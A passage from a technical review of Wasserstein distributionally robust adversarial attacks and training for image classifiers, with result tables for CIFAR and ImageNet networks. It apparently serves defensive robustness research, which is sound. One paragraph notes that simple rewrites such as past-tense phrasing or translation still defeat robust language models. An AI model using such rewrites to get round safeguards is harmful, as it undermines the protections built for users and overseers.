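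At 8/255, the lower estimate was higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks, which is impossible for a true lower bound. Bai and colleagues explain that 8/255 lies outside the region where the loss grows linearly for most networks, so V(0) + εΥ is too small. The lower estimate also depends on the assumption that attacks rarely succeed at small radii. An attacker who stops just past the decision boundary causes an error whose loss is well below W, and so can cause more errors than the formula allows.

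Replacing the linear formula with the loss that W-PGD reaches after 5 or 50 steps improves the estimate but takes more computation. The estimate is still not a certificate, because the attack may not find the highest loss.

### Finding nearby errors before allocating the budget

W-PGD moves images in proportion to their gradients. The optimal attack starts with the images nearest to an error, so any movement that leaves an image correctly classified, or takes it well past the boundary, wastes budget. Le and colleagues designed Wasserstein distributional attacks (WDA) to avoid both kinds of waste by separating the search for errors from the allocation of the budget.

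The search handles each correctly classified image on its own:

1. Select the wrong labels with the highest scores: 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 10 for ImageNet.
2. For each of these labels, take up to 16 steps of length ε/4 in the direction that most raises its score relative to the correct label's.
3. When the image first becomes misclassified, halve the interval between the last correct point and the first wrong one eight times, to get close to the boundary.
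4. Keep the nearest misclassified point found along any of the paths.

The search has no projection, so an image can move up to 4ε from its original position.

The second stage decides how much of each image's mass to send to the points found. Let $w_{iz}$ be the mass that moves from image i to candidate z, where the candidates include the unchanged image. Let $e_z$ be 1 if the network misclassifies z and 0 otherwise. For N images the attack solves

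$$\max_{w\ge0}\;\sum_{i,z}w_{iz}\,e_z\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_z w_{iz}=\frac1N\;\text{ for every } i,\qquad\sum_{i,z}w_{iz}\,d(x_i,z)^p\le\varepsilon^p .$$

This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. With one misclassified candidate per correctly classified image, it is the fractional knapsack problem again. For p = ∞, the attack uses any misclassified candidate within ε.

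The allocation is optimal for the given candidates, but the search may miss misclassified inputs closer to the originals, so the resulting accuracy is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack within the budget.

Le and colleagues tested the same ResNet-18 for which Bai and colleagues reported 46.58% accuracy under the $W_2$ attack at 8/255. Their own run of W-PGD gave 46.71%. Adding refined candidates from W-PGD at both ε and 4ε, and allocating the budget by linear program, lowered accuracy to 31.42%. Using their own search instead lowered it to 25.19%. Most of the drop therefore came from using the budget better and refining W-PGD's points.

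The refinement alone, which moves the points back towards the boundary, lowered average accuracy by between 3 and 20 percentage points for p = 1 and p = 2 across four other attacks and three datasets. For p = ∞, it changed accuracy by 1 to 2 points for W-PGD and by at most 0.03 points for the other attacks. An attacker with an average budget can use the distance saved on one image to perturb another, which a fixed-budget attacker cannot do.

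The next table shows the lowest accuracy Le and colleagues found for several networks. The budget, measured in ℓ∞ distance, is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Clean | Fixed budget | $W_2$ budget | $W_1$ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 25.19% | 12.89% |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.82% | 42.57% | 28.53% |
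| CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues | 93.25% | 70.84% | 38.32% | 24.87% |
| CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues | 93.69% | 65.84% | 40.76% | 27.69% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 4.09% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 52.92% | 25.26% | 2.65% | 0.00% |

The fixed-budget figures for the three ResNet-18 networks come from AutoAttack. To save computation, Le and colleagues used the minimum-margin attack instead for their other 15 networks.

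The new search was the strongest attack at p = 2 on all 18 networks, but not in every other setting. With a fixed budget, it reduced the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy to 58.54%, three points above the accuracy under AutoAttack. On the ImageNet ResNet-18, it reduced accuracy to 26.80% with the fixed budget and 1.30% under $W_1$, while candidates from W-PGD reduced the $W_1$ accuracy to zero. This is probably because the search found no error within 4ε for a few images, whereas W-PGD may move individual images further.

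The whole attack took 4 minutes on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, compared with 104 minutes for AutoAttack on the same hardware. The times were 4 and 45 minutes on CIFAR-100, and 10 and 50 minutes on ImageNet. So an average budget does not have to make testing slower. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because AutoAttack combines four attacks and the minimum-margin attack reached 56.01% under the fixed budget in 2 minutes.

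Results from the stronger attack also support the observation that the two budgets can rank networks differently. Wang and colleagues' network leads Xu and colleagues' by five points under the fixed budget, but trails it by about two and a half points under $W_2$ and about three under $W_1$. These figures are all upper bounds, so an even stronger attack could change the order.

### When a lower loss means more errors

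Le and colleagues count errors directly in their attack. Training usually lowers the worst-case cross-entropy instead, on the assumption that a network with a lower worst-case loss also makes fewer errors under attack. Le and colleagues prove that this assumption can fail completely.

Their first theorem identifies the losses that rank classifiers in the same order as robust accuracy for every dataset, radius and pair of classifiers. For each label, such a loss must take one value for all correct answers and a higher value for all wrong ones. The two values may depend on the label, but the difference between them must be the same for every label. Cross-entropy does not qualify because it keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in a correct answer. The logistic, hinge and DLR losses fail for the same reason.

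The second theorem shows how bad the disagreement can be. For cross-entropy and the other common losses, at any positive radius, there is a dataset on which one classifier makes no errors under any allowed attack, while another has a lower worst-case loss but a worst-case error rate as close to 100% as one likes.

An example with ten classes makes this plausible. Suppose classifier A always gives the correct label a probability of 49% and one wrong label 51%. It is wrong on every input, with a cross-entropy of −log 0.49, or 0.71. Classifier B always gives the correct label 11% and each of the others about 9.9%. It is right on every input, but its cross-entropy is 2.21. An attacker cannot change either classifier's output, so these are also the worst-case losses, and choosing the classifier with the lower loss means choosing A, which is always wrong.

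With K classes, a wrong answer can have a cross-entropy as low as log 2, while a correct answer can have one approaching log K. With two classes, both limits are log 2, so a wrong answer never has a lower loss than a correct one on the same input. Over several inputs, however, a set of answers with more errors can still have a lower average loss.

Both theorems hold for every p from 1 to infinity, so the problem affects Mądry and colleagues' fixed-budget training as much as WRM and gives no reason to prefer either budget. The example works even without an attacker, since ordinary cross-entropy training has the same defect and still produces accurate networks. The theorems rule out only a guarantee that holds for all classifiers and datasets.

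The evidence from trained networks is modest. Le and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other networks on the full test set. One of the eight had higher accuracy under attack than the ResNet-18 but a higher cross-entropy, for each of p = 1, 2 and ∞. They also found individual images that one network misclassified with a lower loss than another network that classified them correctly, but they had selected these images to show the effect.

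AutoAttack works well with cross-entropy and DLR because, under a fixed budget, the loss only has to guide the attack to an error on each image. Under an average budget, the loss also determines which images receive the budget. Replacing DLR with ReDLR lowered average accuracy under W-PGD from 79.00% to 45.46%.

### Weak networks or an unfair comparison

Part of the fall from 55.54% to 25.19% comes from giving both attackers the same ε, as in the four-point example, so the weakness that fixed-budget tests missed may be less serious than it looks.

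In the published results, AutoAttack lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy from 84.59% to 55.54%, so it caused errors on 29.05% of the images. It moved each of these by at most ε, and the others could have stayed in place. The same errors therefore need a mean squared movement of at most 0.2905ε², so a $W_2$ budget of 0.54ε, or about 4.3/255, is enough. The corresponding $W_1$ budget is at most 2.3/255. To make the attackers equally strong on this network, the $W_2$ attacker should get little more than half the fixed budget, and the $W_1$ attacker less than a third of it.

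These matched budgets apply only to this network, because they depend on how far the images are from its nearest errors. One could choose the budgets on one reference network and use them for all the others. This would show which networks do relatively better against each attacker, but the result would depend on the reference network.

An attacker with an average budget may also move a few images so far that their labels no longer fit, but this probably explains little of the drop under $W_2$. The attack caused errors on 59.40% of the images. Since the mean squared movement over the whole test set is at most ε², the root mean square movement of those images is at most 1.3ε, or about 10.4/255.

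The search found errors within ε for 26.05% of the images, so the remaining 33.35% moved further than the fixed budget allows. Their root mean square movement is at most 1.73ε, or about 13.9/255. The low accuracy under attack therefore comes mainly from many images moving somewhat beyond 8/255, and no image moves beyond 32/255.

Whether this is a weakness depends on which changes the network ought to withstand. If a photograph is still easy to recognise after a change of 14/255, the fixed-budget test counts a third of the images as safe even though a slightly stronger attacker can make the network misclassify them. But if such changes often make the original label wrong, the $W_2$ figure is too pessimistic. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people disagree with the original labels of some attacked images even at 8/255, which is some evidence for the second possibility. Neither Bai and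 colleagues nor Le and colleagues report showing the altered images to people, which would be the most direct way to find out.

There is more reason for pessimism under $W_1$, where long movements use relatively less of the budget. An average movement of 4/255 was enough to make the ImageNet ResNet-18 misclassify every image. A network with no robustness at all would also score zero, so a useful $W_1$ test would need a smaller radius.

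Testing at several radii would avoid much of the difficulty. Fixed-budget accuracy at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 would show how many images are close to an error and how many are far from one. The $W_2$ figure combines that information into one number, which makes networks easier to rank but hides whether the errors came from many small changes or fewer large ones.

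## Fine-tuning image classifiers against an average budget

Networks on RobustBench lose much more accuracy when an attacker can share one budget of the same ε among all the test images than when each image has its own limit. WRM is awkward for training against a shared budget because it fixes γ, so the budget changes as the network learns. Two later methods aim at a chosen budget. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) adjusts γ during training. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the $W_2$ attack W-PGD inside TRADES and uses it to train finished networks a little further (fine-tuning).

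### One objective for several training methods

WRM's loss depends on one altered image and its label. TRADES does not fit this form, because it compares the network's output on the altered image with its output on the original. Bui and colleagues therefore give each training example two copies of its image, so that a data point becomes (x, x, y). The adversary may move only the first copy. Moving the second copy or changing the label has infinite cost. Duality then gives the objective

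$$\min_{\theta,\,\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big\{g(\theta;x',x,y)-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

The choice of g determines the training method:

- For PGD training, g is the cross-entropy on the original image plus β times the cross-entropy on the altered one.
- For TRADES, the second term is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two outputs.
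- MART, a variant of TRADES, multiplies that divergence by one minus the probability that the network gives the correct label, so images with uncertain predictions count for more.

Bui and colleagues recover the original methods by setting the cost c equal to the distance up to ε and infinite beyond it. No image can then move further than ε, so the average cost cannot exceed ε. The limit on the average therefore has no effect, and the objective reduces to fixed-budget training. This equivalence does not favor either budget, because the fixed limit is built into the cost.

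An infinite cost has no useful gradient, so the training algorithm replaces it with a steep but finite one. With d for the distance between x and x′,

$$\hat c(x',x)=\begin{cases} d & \text{if } d<\varepsilon,\\ \varepsilon+\dfrac{d-\varepsilon}{\tau} & \text{if } d\ge\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

As τ approaches zero, the limit becomes hard again. At τ = 1, the transport cost is the plain distance, and the adversary has a true $W_1$ budget. Bui and colleagues recommend setting τ to twice the attack's step size, or 4/255 on CIFAR-10. Moving one image by 9 grey levels then has about the same transport cost as moving nine images by 8 levels each, so the method is much closer to a fixed budget than to an average one. At τ = 1, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 68.7%, compared with 80.1% to 86.4% for the networks in their main comparison.

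Each training step has three parts:

1. Starting from a random point within ε of each image, alternate between a step that raises g and a step, scaled by γ, that lowers the cost. The only hard limit is the valid range of pixel values.
2. Update the penalty weight with $\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta_\gamma(\varepsilon-\bar c)$, where $\bar c$ is the mean cost over the batch.
3. Update the network's weights using the original and altered images.

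γ falls if the images have moved less than the budget allows, so they can move further at the next step, and rises if they have moved too far.

### Gains under fixed-budget attacks

The next table shows each original method's accuracy before the arrow and its softened version's accuracy after it. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 of the pixel range, or about 2.6/255, for CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
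|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.4% → 86.4% | 42.5% → 44.8% | 72.4% → 73.5% | 39.3% → 41.9% |
| TRADES | 80.8% → 84.4% | 49.1% → 49.9% | 68.1% → 69.6% | 46.7% → 47.8% |
| MART | 81.9% → 80.1% | 48.2% → 49.1% | 68.1% → 67.5% | 44.8% → 48.5% |

Every method improved under AutoAttack, but these scores come from 1,000 test images, so the 0.8-point gain for TRADES on CIFAR-10 amounts to eight images. Bui and colleagues write that the gain over PGD training exceeds 3 points against all attacks on both datasets, but their AutoAttack results show gains of 2.3 and 2.6 points.

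They also ran AutoAttack on the full CIFAR-10 test set with a larger network. In this test, the gains were 0.9 points over PGD training, 0.6 over TRADES and 0.5 over adversarial weight perturbation, a method that also perturbs the network's weights during training.

The evaluation was strong for its time. Besides AutoAttack, it included PGD with 200 steps, an attack that searches along the decision boundary, and adversarial examples made for other networks. But these attacks all treat each image separately, so the results do not show whether the softened methods help against an average budget. W-PGD did not appear until a year later.

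The softened adversary may have produced these gains just by being stronger. By the end of training, 77.9% of the pixel changes were larger than ε, though none exceeded 1.1ε. The largest change to an image averaged 0.034, compared with 0.031 for ordinary PGD, so the adversary went over its nominal budget in ℓ∞ distance. Bui and colleagues checked this explanation by training with PGD at a fixed budget of 0.034. Averaged over six attack radii from 8/255 to 20/255, accuracy rose by 0.75 points, compared with 3.08 for the softened method, so the larger budget explains about a quarter of the improvement. A fixed budget of 0.037 brought no gain.

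The gains were far larger on MNIST when the attack's radius exceeded the training radius of 0.3. At 0.375, accuracy was 5.8% for TRADES and 95.1% for its softened version. At 0.425, the figures were 0.1% and 88.5%. Bui and colleagues attacked the models only with PGD at these radii, and masked gradients could also produce such accuracies. On CIFAR-10, the gains at 20/255 were between 1.8 and 3.5 points.

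*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* repeats the comparison with PGD training over three random seeds, using a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255 on both datasets. Robust accuracy here is under ten steps of PGD:

| Dataset and method | Clean | Robust, best epoch | Robust, final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 84.80% | 52.91% | 45.16% |
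| CIFAR-10, softened version | 83.87% | 53.23% | 46.60% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 57.42% | 29.37% | 21.87% |
| CIFAR-100, softened version | 56.20% | 29.35% | 22.07% |

The advantage almost disappears at the best epoch. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the softened version scored 42.81% against 41.62% for PGD training at 8/255, but 64.92% against 65.18% at 4/255. Both methods overfit badly late in training, so stopping PGD training at the right epoch helps much more than softening its budget. The same paper's own method also gives more weight to images with high loss, but its final accuracy of 48.58% on CIFAR-10 was still more than four points below the best epoch of plain PGD training.

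### Sharing one budget among batches

A fixed budget suits training on small batches because each image can be attacked without information about the others. Under a $W_2$ budget, the distance an image should move depends on how its gradient norm compares with Υ, the root mean square gradient norm over the whole training set. W-PGD also rescales all the perturbations together to keep within the budget. Υ and the rescaling both change after every weight update, so an exact attack would have to process all 40,000 training images for every batch of 512.

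Bai and colleagues approximate it. Before each batch, they estimate Υ from a random 10% of the training set. They call the new estimate $\hat\Upsilon$ and update a running value:

$$\Upsilon\leftarrow\Upsilon+\eta\,(\hat\Upsilon-\Upsilon).$$

With η = 0.1 this smooths out the noise in the estimates, and with η = 1 it keeps only the latest one. The best result for each of their networks used η = 1. The batch B then receives the budget

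$$\varepsilon_B=\varepsilon\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon},$$

where $\Upsilon_B$ is the root mean square gradient norm within the batch. W-PGD takes 20 steps on the batch and shares $\varepsilon_B$ among its images.

Suppose the data consist of two equal batches with root mean square gradients of 1 and 3. Then Υ is √5, and a total budget of 8/255 gives the batches budgets of 3.6/255 and 10.7/255. The root mean square of these two budgets is 8/255, and it equals the total budget whenever Υ is exact and the weights stay fixed during a pass through the data. Real batches of 512 random images should differ much less than these two, so most of the variation will be between images within a batch.

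The sample contains about 4,000 images, so each estimate takes roughly as many gradient calculations as eight attack steps on the batch, which adds about 40% to the computation for the attack's 20 steps. With 20 million synthetic images, a 10% sample for each batch would contain two million images, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure would no longer be feasible.

The approximation also weakens the attack. Compared with W-PGD applied to all the data at once, the batch version left accuracy 6.4 points higher on the original TRADES network and 7.3 points higher on one by Chen and Lee. The two attacks were almost equally strong on a network by Cui and colleagues.

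The attack uses the ReDLR loss, which is flat on misclassified images. This suits the attack but gives the weight update no gradient for correcting those errors, so Bai and colleagues train the network with cross-entropy in both terms of the TRADES objective, with β = 6.

### Five networks after at most 20 epochs

Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five RobustBench networks on the original CIFAR-10 images, with a $W_2$ budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance. They either reset the last layer and trained only that layer, or added a little noise to all the weights and trained the whole network. Combined with two learning rates and two values of η, this gave eight settings per network. For each setting they trained for 20 epochs and kept the epoch with the highest $W_2$ accuracy on 10,000 validation images held out from the original training set. The table shows the best setting for each network, with accuracy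 before and after fine-tuning:

| Network | Added images in original training | Clean | Fixed budget | $W_2$ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Chen and Lee | none | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
| Gowal and colleagues | external photographs | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| Cui and colleagues | 20 million synthetic | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
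| Wang and colleagues | 20 million synthetic | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

All five networks improved under the $W_2$ attack but lost clean accuracy. The two trained only on CIFAR-10 gained 7.5 and 9.7 points under $W_2$ and also improved under the fixed budget. The other three gained 1.2 to 4.9 points under $W_2$ but lost 1.4 to 3.1 points under the fixed budget.

Only one of eight fine-tuning settings improved the $W_2$ accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' network. It added 1.2 points but lowered clean and fixed-budget accuracy by more than three points each. Cui and colleagues' network achieved a better tradeoff than the one in the table when its last layer had a lower learning rate, reaching 57.46% under $W_2$ and keeping 91.14% clean and 70.26% fixed-budget accuracy. Training all its layers at the higher rate reduced clean accuracy to as low as 57.68%.

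The attacks in these tests were fairly weak. The fixed-budget test used a 20-step cross-entropy attack, which left the original TRADES network at 57.05% accuracy, while RobustBench lists 53.08%. This four-point gap is larger than the fixed-budget gain from fine-tuning. The $W_2$ test used 20 steps of W-PGD with ReDLR, nearly the same attack as in training, so the networks may have learned to resist this attack without becoming equally robust to others. The gains could shrink considerably under Le and colleagues' stronger attack. Running both that attack and AutoAttack on each network before and after fine-tuning would show how much of the improvement is real.

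### The missing control

Bai and colleagues do not report a control model fine-tuned using fixed-budget TRADES with the same added noise, learning rates, number of epochs and method of choosing the best epoch. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the average budget and how much from further training.

Further training may explain part of the improvement, because choosing a good epoch on validation data can recover robustness lost to overfitting. This may partly explain why the TRADES network gained 2.9 points under a fixed budget, which the new training did not target. The learning rate and η also mattered. When Bai and colleagues varied them while training all the layers of this network, its $W_2$ accuracy ranged from 45.20% to 50.53%.

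The best evidence for a specific effect comes from the two networks trained on synthetic images, whose $W_2$ accuracy rose while their fixed-budget accuracy fell. A general improvement would not normally have both effects. But fixed-budget training at a somewhat larger radius might, because it also pushes the boundary away from images that are already safe at 8/255, perhaps making images closer to it less robust. A second control at about 10/255 would test this explanation.

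An ordinary control would also help explain the losses. The three networks trained with added images were fine-tuned on 40,000 original images without the added ones, and this change alone could have reduced their robustness somewhat. Bai and colleagues suggest training from scratch with separate terms for clean accuracy, the $W_2$ budget and the fixed budget, but left this to future work because of the computation it would need.

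### Language and vision-language models

The closest work on language models in 2025 and 2026 uses Wasserstein balls to prepare for changes in preference data, rather than for an attacker who rewrites a particular prompt to make the model fail. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the one people preferred more likely relative to the other, with a frozen copy of the model as a reference. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) considers all preference distributions within a Wasserstein ball around the training data, so that the model still performs well if its users want something slightly different. According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), other researchers have extended REBEL, another preference-training method, in the same way.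 *TPO* (2026) also allows for changes in the mix of user groups and in the prompts.

The ground cost is harder to choose for text than for images, because a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a change of a few grey levels rarely alters what a photograph shows. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the ground cost may not reflect what people consider similar, and that conservative training can make a model less useful on average.

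Methods that do train language models against attacks use other forms of distributional robustness. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) perturbs embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text inside the model, and gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. It limits how far these weights may change with an f-divergence, such as Kullback-Leibler divergence. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, combined embedding perturbations with new prompts from a diffusion language model so that training would cover simple rewrites that still defeat robust models, such as putting a request in the past tense or translating it. They call the method distributional adversarial training because it samples from an approximation of the data distribution.

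*Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) puts a $W_1$ ball around the training domains of CLIP, a vision-language model that matches images with text. It learns only the prompts and leaves CLIP's image and text encoders unchanged. The aim is to classify images from new domains rather than to resist attacks. Volpi and colleagues studied the same problem with WRM's penalty.

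## Stronger adversaries for penalised training, and what they cost

WRM and the later training methods search for each image's worst-case position by gradient ascent from that image alone. This search is guaranteed to succeed only when γ is too large to allow a strong attack on most image networks. In September 2026, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues studied what goes wrong at smaller γ. Separate searches can stop at different local maxima, and two examples may each end up at a point that the other could have reached at lower transport cost, so the attack incurs more transport cost than necessary.

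### Examples that cross paths

Their smallest example has two points in a plane, A at (−1, 1) and B at (1, −1), with γ = 3. The loss forms two long horizontal ridges. The low ridge peaks at (6, 2) with a loss of 200, and the high ridge peaks at (−6, −2) with a loss of 500.

A starts closer to the low ridge, so gradient ascent moves it up and to the right, to (2.17, 1.98). B climbs the high ridge to the left and stops at (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances are 11.0 and 25.6, a total of 36.6. If A and B exchanged destinations, the total would fall to 28.0 and the loss would stay the same, because they would still end at the same two points.

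A transport map T is cyclically monotone if no such exchange, among any number of examples, lowers the total squared distance. For every set of examples and every permutation σ of them,

$$\sum_i\|T(x_i)-x_i\|^2\;\le\;\sum_i\|T(x_{\sigma(i)})-x_i\|^2 .$$

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the attacker's optimal map has this property for any γ and any shape of loss. At the optimum, each example's loss minus penalty is at least as high at its own destination as at any other example's. Adding these inequalities cancels the losses, because both sides contain the same destinations, and leaves the inequality above. With labelled data, the losses cancel only between examples that share a label.

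The Monge gap measures the waste. It is the mean squared distance that T moves the examples, minus the smallest mean squared distance that would produce the same set of destinations:

$$\mathcal M(T)=\mathbb E\,\|T(x)-x\|^2-W_2(P,T_\#P)^2 ,$$

where $T_\#P$ is the distribution after the move. Call the attacker's shortfall the difference between the best possible mean of loss minus penalty and the mean that T achieves. Then

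$$\text{shortfall}\;\ge\;\gamma\,\mathcal M(T),$$

because exchanging destinations in the cheapest way saves γ times the gap and leaves the loss unchanged. In the example the gap is (36.6 − 28.0)/2 = 4.3, so the attacker falls short by at least 12.9.

The true shortfall is much larger, because sending both points to B's destination raises the mean of loss minus penalty from about 259 to 403, a gain of about 145. Most of the shortfall comes from A being stuck on the low ridge, which also causes the paths to cross. A small Monge gap therefore doesn't prove that an attack is strong, and even a map that leaves every example in place has a gap of zero.

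The shortfall limits what training can achieve. For losses that are convex in the model's weights, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues bound the final robust loss by the best possible value plus two terms. The first shrinks as one over the square root of the number of updates, but the second is the attacker's average shortfall, which more training does not remove. The bound does not cover deep networks, whose losses are not convex in the weights.

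### Reassigning destinations within a batch

Their first remedy, multi-start particle ascent, lets the examples in a batch share what their searches have found:

1. Draw a batch of examples and start with a pool of candidate positions that contains the examples themselves.
2. For each example, pick the candidate with the highest loss minus penalty, measuring the penalty from that example's own starting point. Several examples may pick the same candidate.
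3. Run gradient ascent from the chosen positions and put the results in the pool in place of the old candidates.
4. Repeat the choice and the ascent for a few rounds, then make one last choice.
5. Update the model's weights on the final positions.

In the two-point example, A moves to B's starting point in the first round, because the higher loss there outweighs the penalty. Both points then climb the high ridge. The last choice ensures that the map is cyclically monotone on the batch.

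Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also prove that, for every γ, the method comes within any chosen tolerance of the best attack if the batch is large enough and the data can fall anywhere in the input space. Such a batch will contain an example close to almost every good destination. But the batch size the theorem requires grows exponentially with the dimension. For images of 3,072 pixel values, halving the tolerance multiplies the required size by about $2^{1536}$, so the theorem does not apply to any batch that fits in a computer. With a small batch, reassignment can do harm, since an example may jump to a position that looks better at first but leads to a lower peak.

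### One map from a convex network

The other remedy replaces the separate searches with a single function that maps every input to its new position. A map is cyclically monotone exactly when its value at each point is the gradient (or a subgradient) of a single convex function, by a classical theorem of convex analysis. In one dimension, the derivative of a convex function never decreases, so the map never reverses the order of two points.

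Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore train an input-convex network. It takes an image and returns one number, ψ(x), and its design guarantees that ψ is a convex function of the image. The weights between hidden layers are positive, the activation functions are convex and increasing, and the last layer adds a convex quadratic term. The gradient of ψ with respect to the image is the altered image. A training step has three parts:

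1. Take 20 gradient steps on the convex network's weights to raise the batch's mean loss minus penalty.
2. Replace each image x by ∇ψ(x).
3. Update the classifier on the altered images with their original labels.

The map starts close to the identity and keeps its weights from one batch to the next, so it can alter images it has never seen, whereas reassignment has to start again with each batch. The optimal attack is the gradient of a convex function, so the convexity constraint does not exclude it, but a network of limited size may not be able to represent it.

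### Smoothing the worst case

Other researchers deal with the many local maxima by no longer looking for a single destination. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* adds an entropy term to the transport cost, which spreads each example over many positions. *A Data-Driven Approach to Robust Hypothesis Testing Using Sinkhorn Uncertainty Sets* (2022) writes out the result. With squared distance as the cost, the density at x′ is proportional to

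$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell(\theta;x',y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|^2}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where κ sets the amount of smoothing. Suppose loss minus penalty is 1.0 at one position and 0.8 at another. With κ = 0.1 the better position is 7.4 times as likely, and with κ = 1 it is only 1.2 times as likely. As κ approaches zero, all the mass goes to the best position, as in WRM.

Up to a constant, the loss that training minimizes for each example becomes

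$$\kappa\log\,\mathbb E_{x'}\big[\exp(\ell(\theta;x',y)/\kappa)\big],$$

where x′ is the original image plus Gaussian noise of variance κ/(2γ) in each pixel value. Random sampling replaces the search for a maximum, so the method needs neither a smooth loss nor a large γ. The difficulty is that the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, too low. The error grows as κ shrinks, because a few rare samples then dominate the average. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, adds that proofs for this approach often assume a bounded loss, and that it gives the worst-case distribution only indirectly. Wang's own algorithms sample from that distribution while they train the model.

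Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also draw samples from the smoothed worst case directly. Their Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao sampler keeps several copies of each image, each with a weight, and repeats three operations:

1. Move every copy by a gradient step on loss minus penalty, and add Gaussian noise.
2. Raise the weights of copies with a high loss minus penalty and lower the others.
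3. When a copy's weight becomes very small, move it to the position of another copy and split their combined weight equally.

Without the noise and the weights, this is WRM's gradient ascent. The noise lets a copy escape a poor local maximum, and the third operation avoids computation on copies that remain stuck.

Xu and Zhu fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs with each method, using eight copies per image for the samplers. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under the strongest of their three Euclidean PGD attacks:

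| Method | Clean | Under attack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.65% | 21.68% | 19 |
| WRM | 93.73% | 28.76% | 195 |
| Sinkhorn, random sampling | 85.88% | 68.00% | 85 |
| Noisy ascent without weights | 87.91% | 72.30% | 711 |
| Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao | 88.90% | 73.27% | 1,022 |

The smoothed methods gain about 40 points under attack and lose between 5 and 8 on clean images. Much of this may come from the noise alone. Where the loss is flat, WRM leaves an image unchanged, while the smoothed worst case is the original image plus Gaussian noise. In this experiment, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16 in each of the network's 3,072 input values, giving it a Euclidean length of almost 9, so the smoothed attackers are far more disruptive than WRM at the same γ. Training on images with plain Gaussian noise of that size would show how much the search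 for a worst case adds.

### Accuracy and training time

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared all these attackers on CIFAR-10 at the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean images for 200 epochs, then trained it for another 50 against each attacker. The penalised methods used γ = 30. The "unconstrained network" is a learned map with the same depth and width as the convex one but no convexity constraint.

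| Attacker in training | Clean | AutoAttack | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.12% | 0.20% | not given |
| Fixed budget | 90.05% | 50.26% | 659 |
| Separate ascent (WRM at small γ) | 90.08% | 48.86% | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn | 90.00% | 49.61% | 6,241 |
| Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao | 91.03% | 50.37% | 6,396 |
| Unconstrained network | 89.46% | 44.27% | 11,051 |
| Batch reassignment | 91.39% | 54.47% | 3,612 |
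| Convex network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 4,037 |

Separate ascent did slightly worse than the fixed budget and took twice as long to train. The extra time is odd, since both methods take 20 ascent steps and choose step sizes by the same rule. The penalised search may need to try more step sizes before one satisfies the rule. Smoothing took almost ten times as long as the fixed budget and brought no clear benefit.

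The two new methods did better on both kinds of accuracy. The convex network gained 7.45 points over fixed-budget training under AutoAttack, but took about six times as long to train. Separate ascent took a third as long as the convex network in Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' table, although they write that the convex network trains faster than every other DRO baseline.

The times are also ambiguous, because the main text treats them as totals while an appendix describes them as seconds per epoch on four A100 graphics cards. Totals seem more likely, since Xu and Zhu needed only 195 seconds for an epoch of WRM on a laptop, using a similar network and the same number of ascent steps. The ratios between methods are the same either way.

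Sinkhorn training requires so much computation partly because of the choice of algorithm. In Xu and Zhu's experiment, the random-sampling version needed less computation than WRM. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found its estimates too variable for images and used a slower sampler with eight copies of each image. Simpler problems can be solved with much less computation. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026) update a decision with one gradient step per observation and prove how fast it improves. Their losses must be built from finitely many pieces that are concave in the data, as in deciding how much stock to order.

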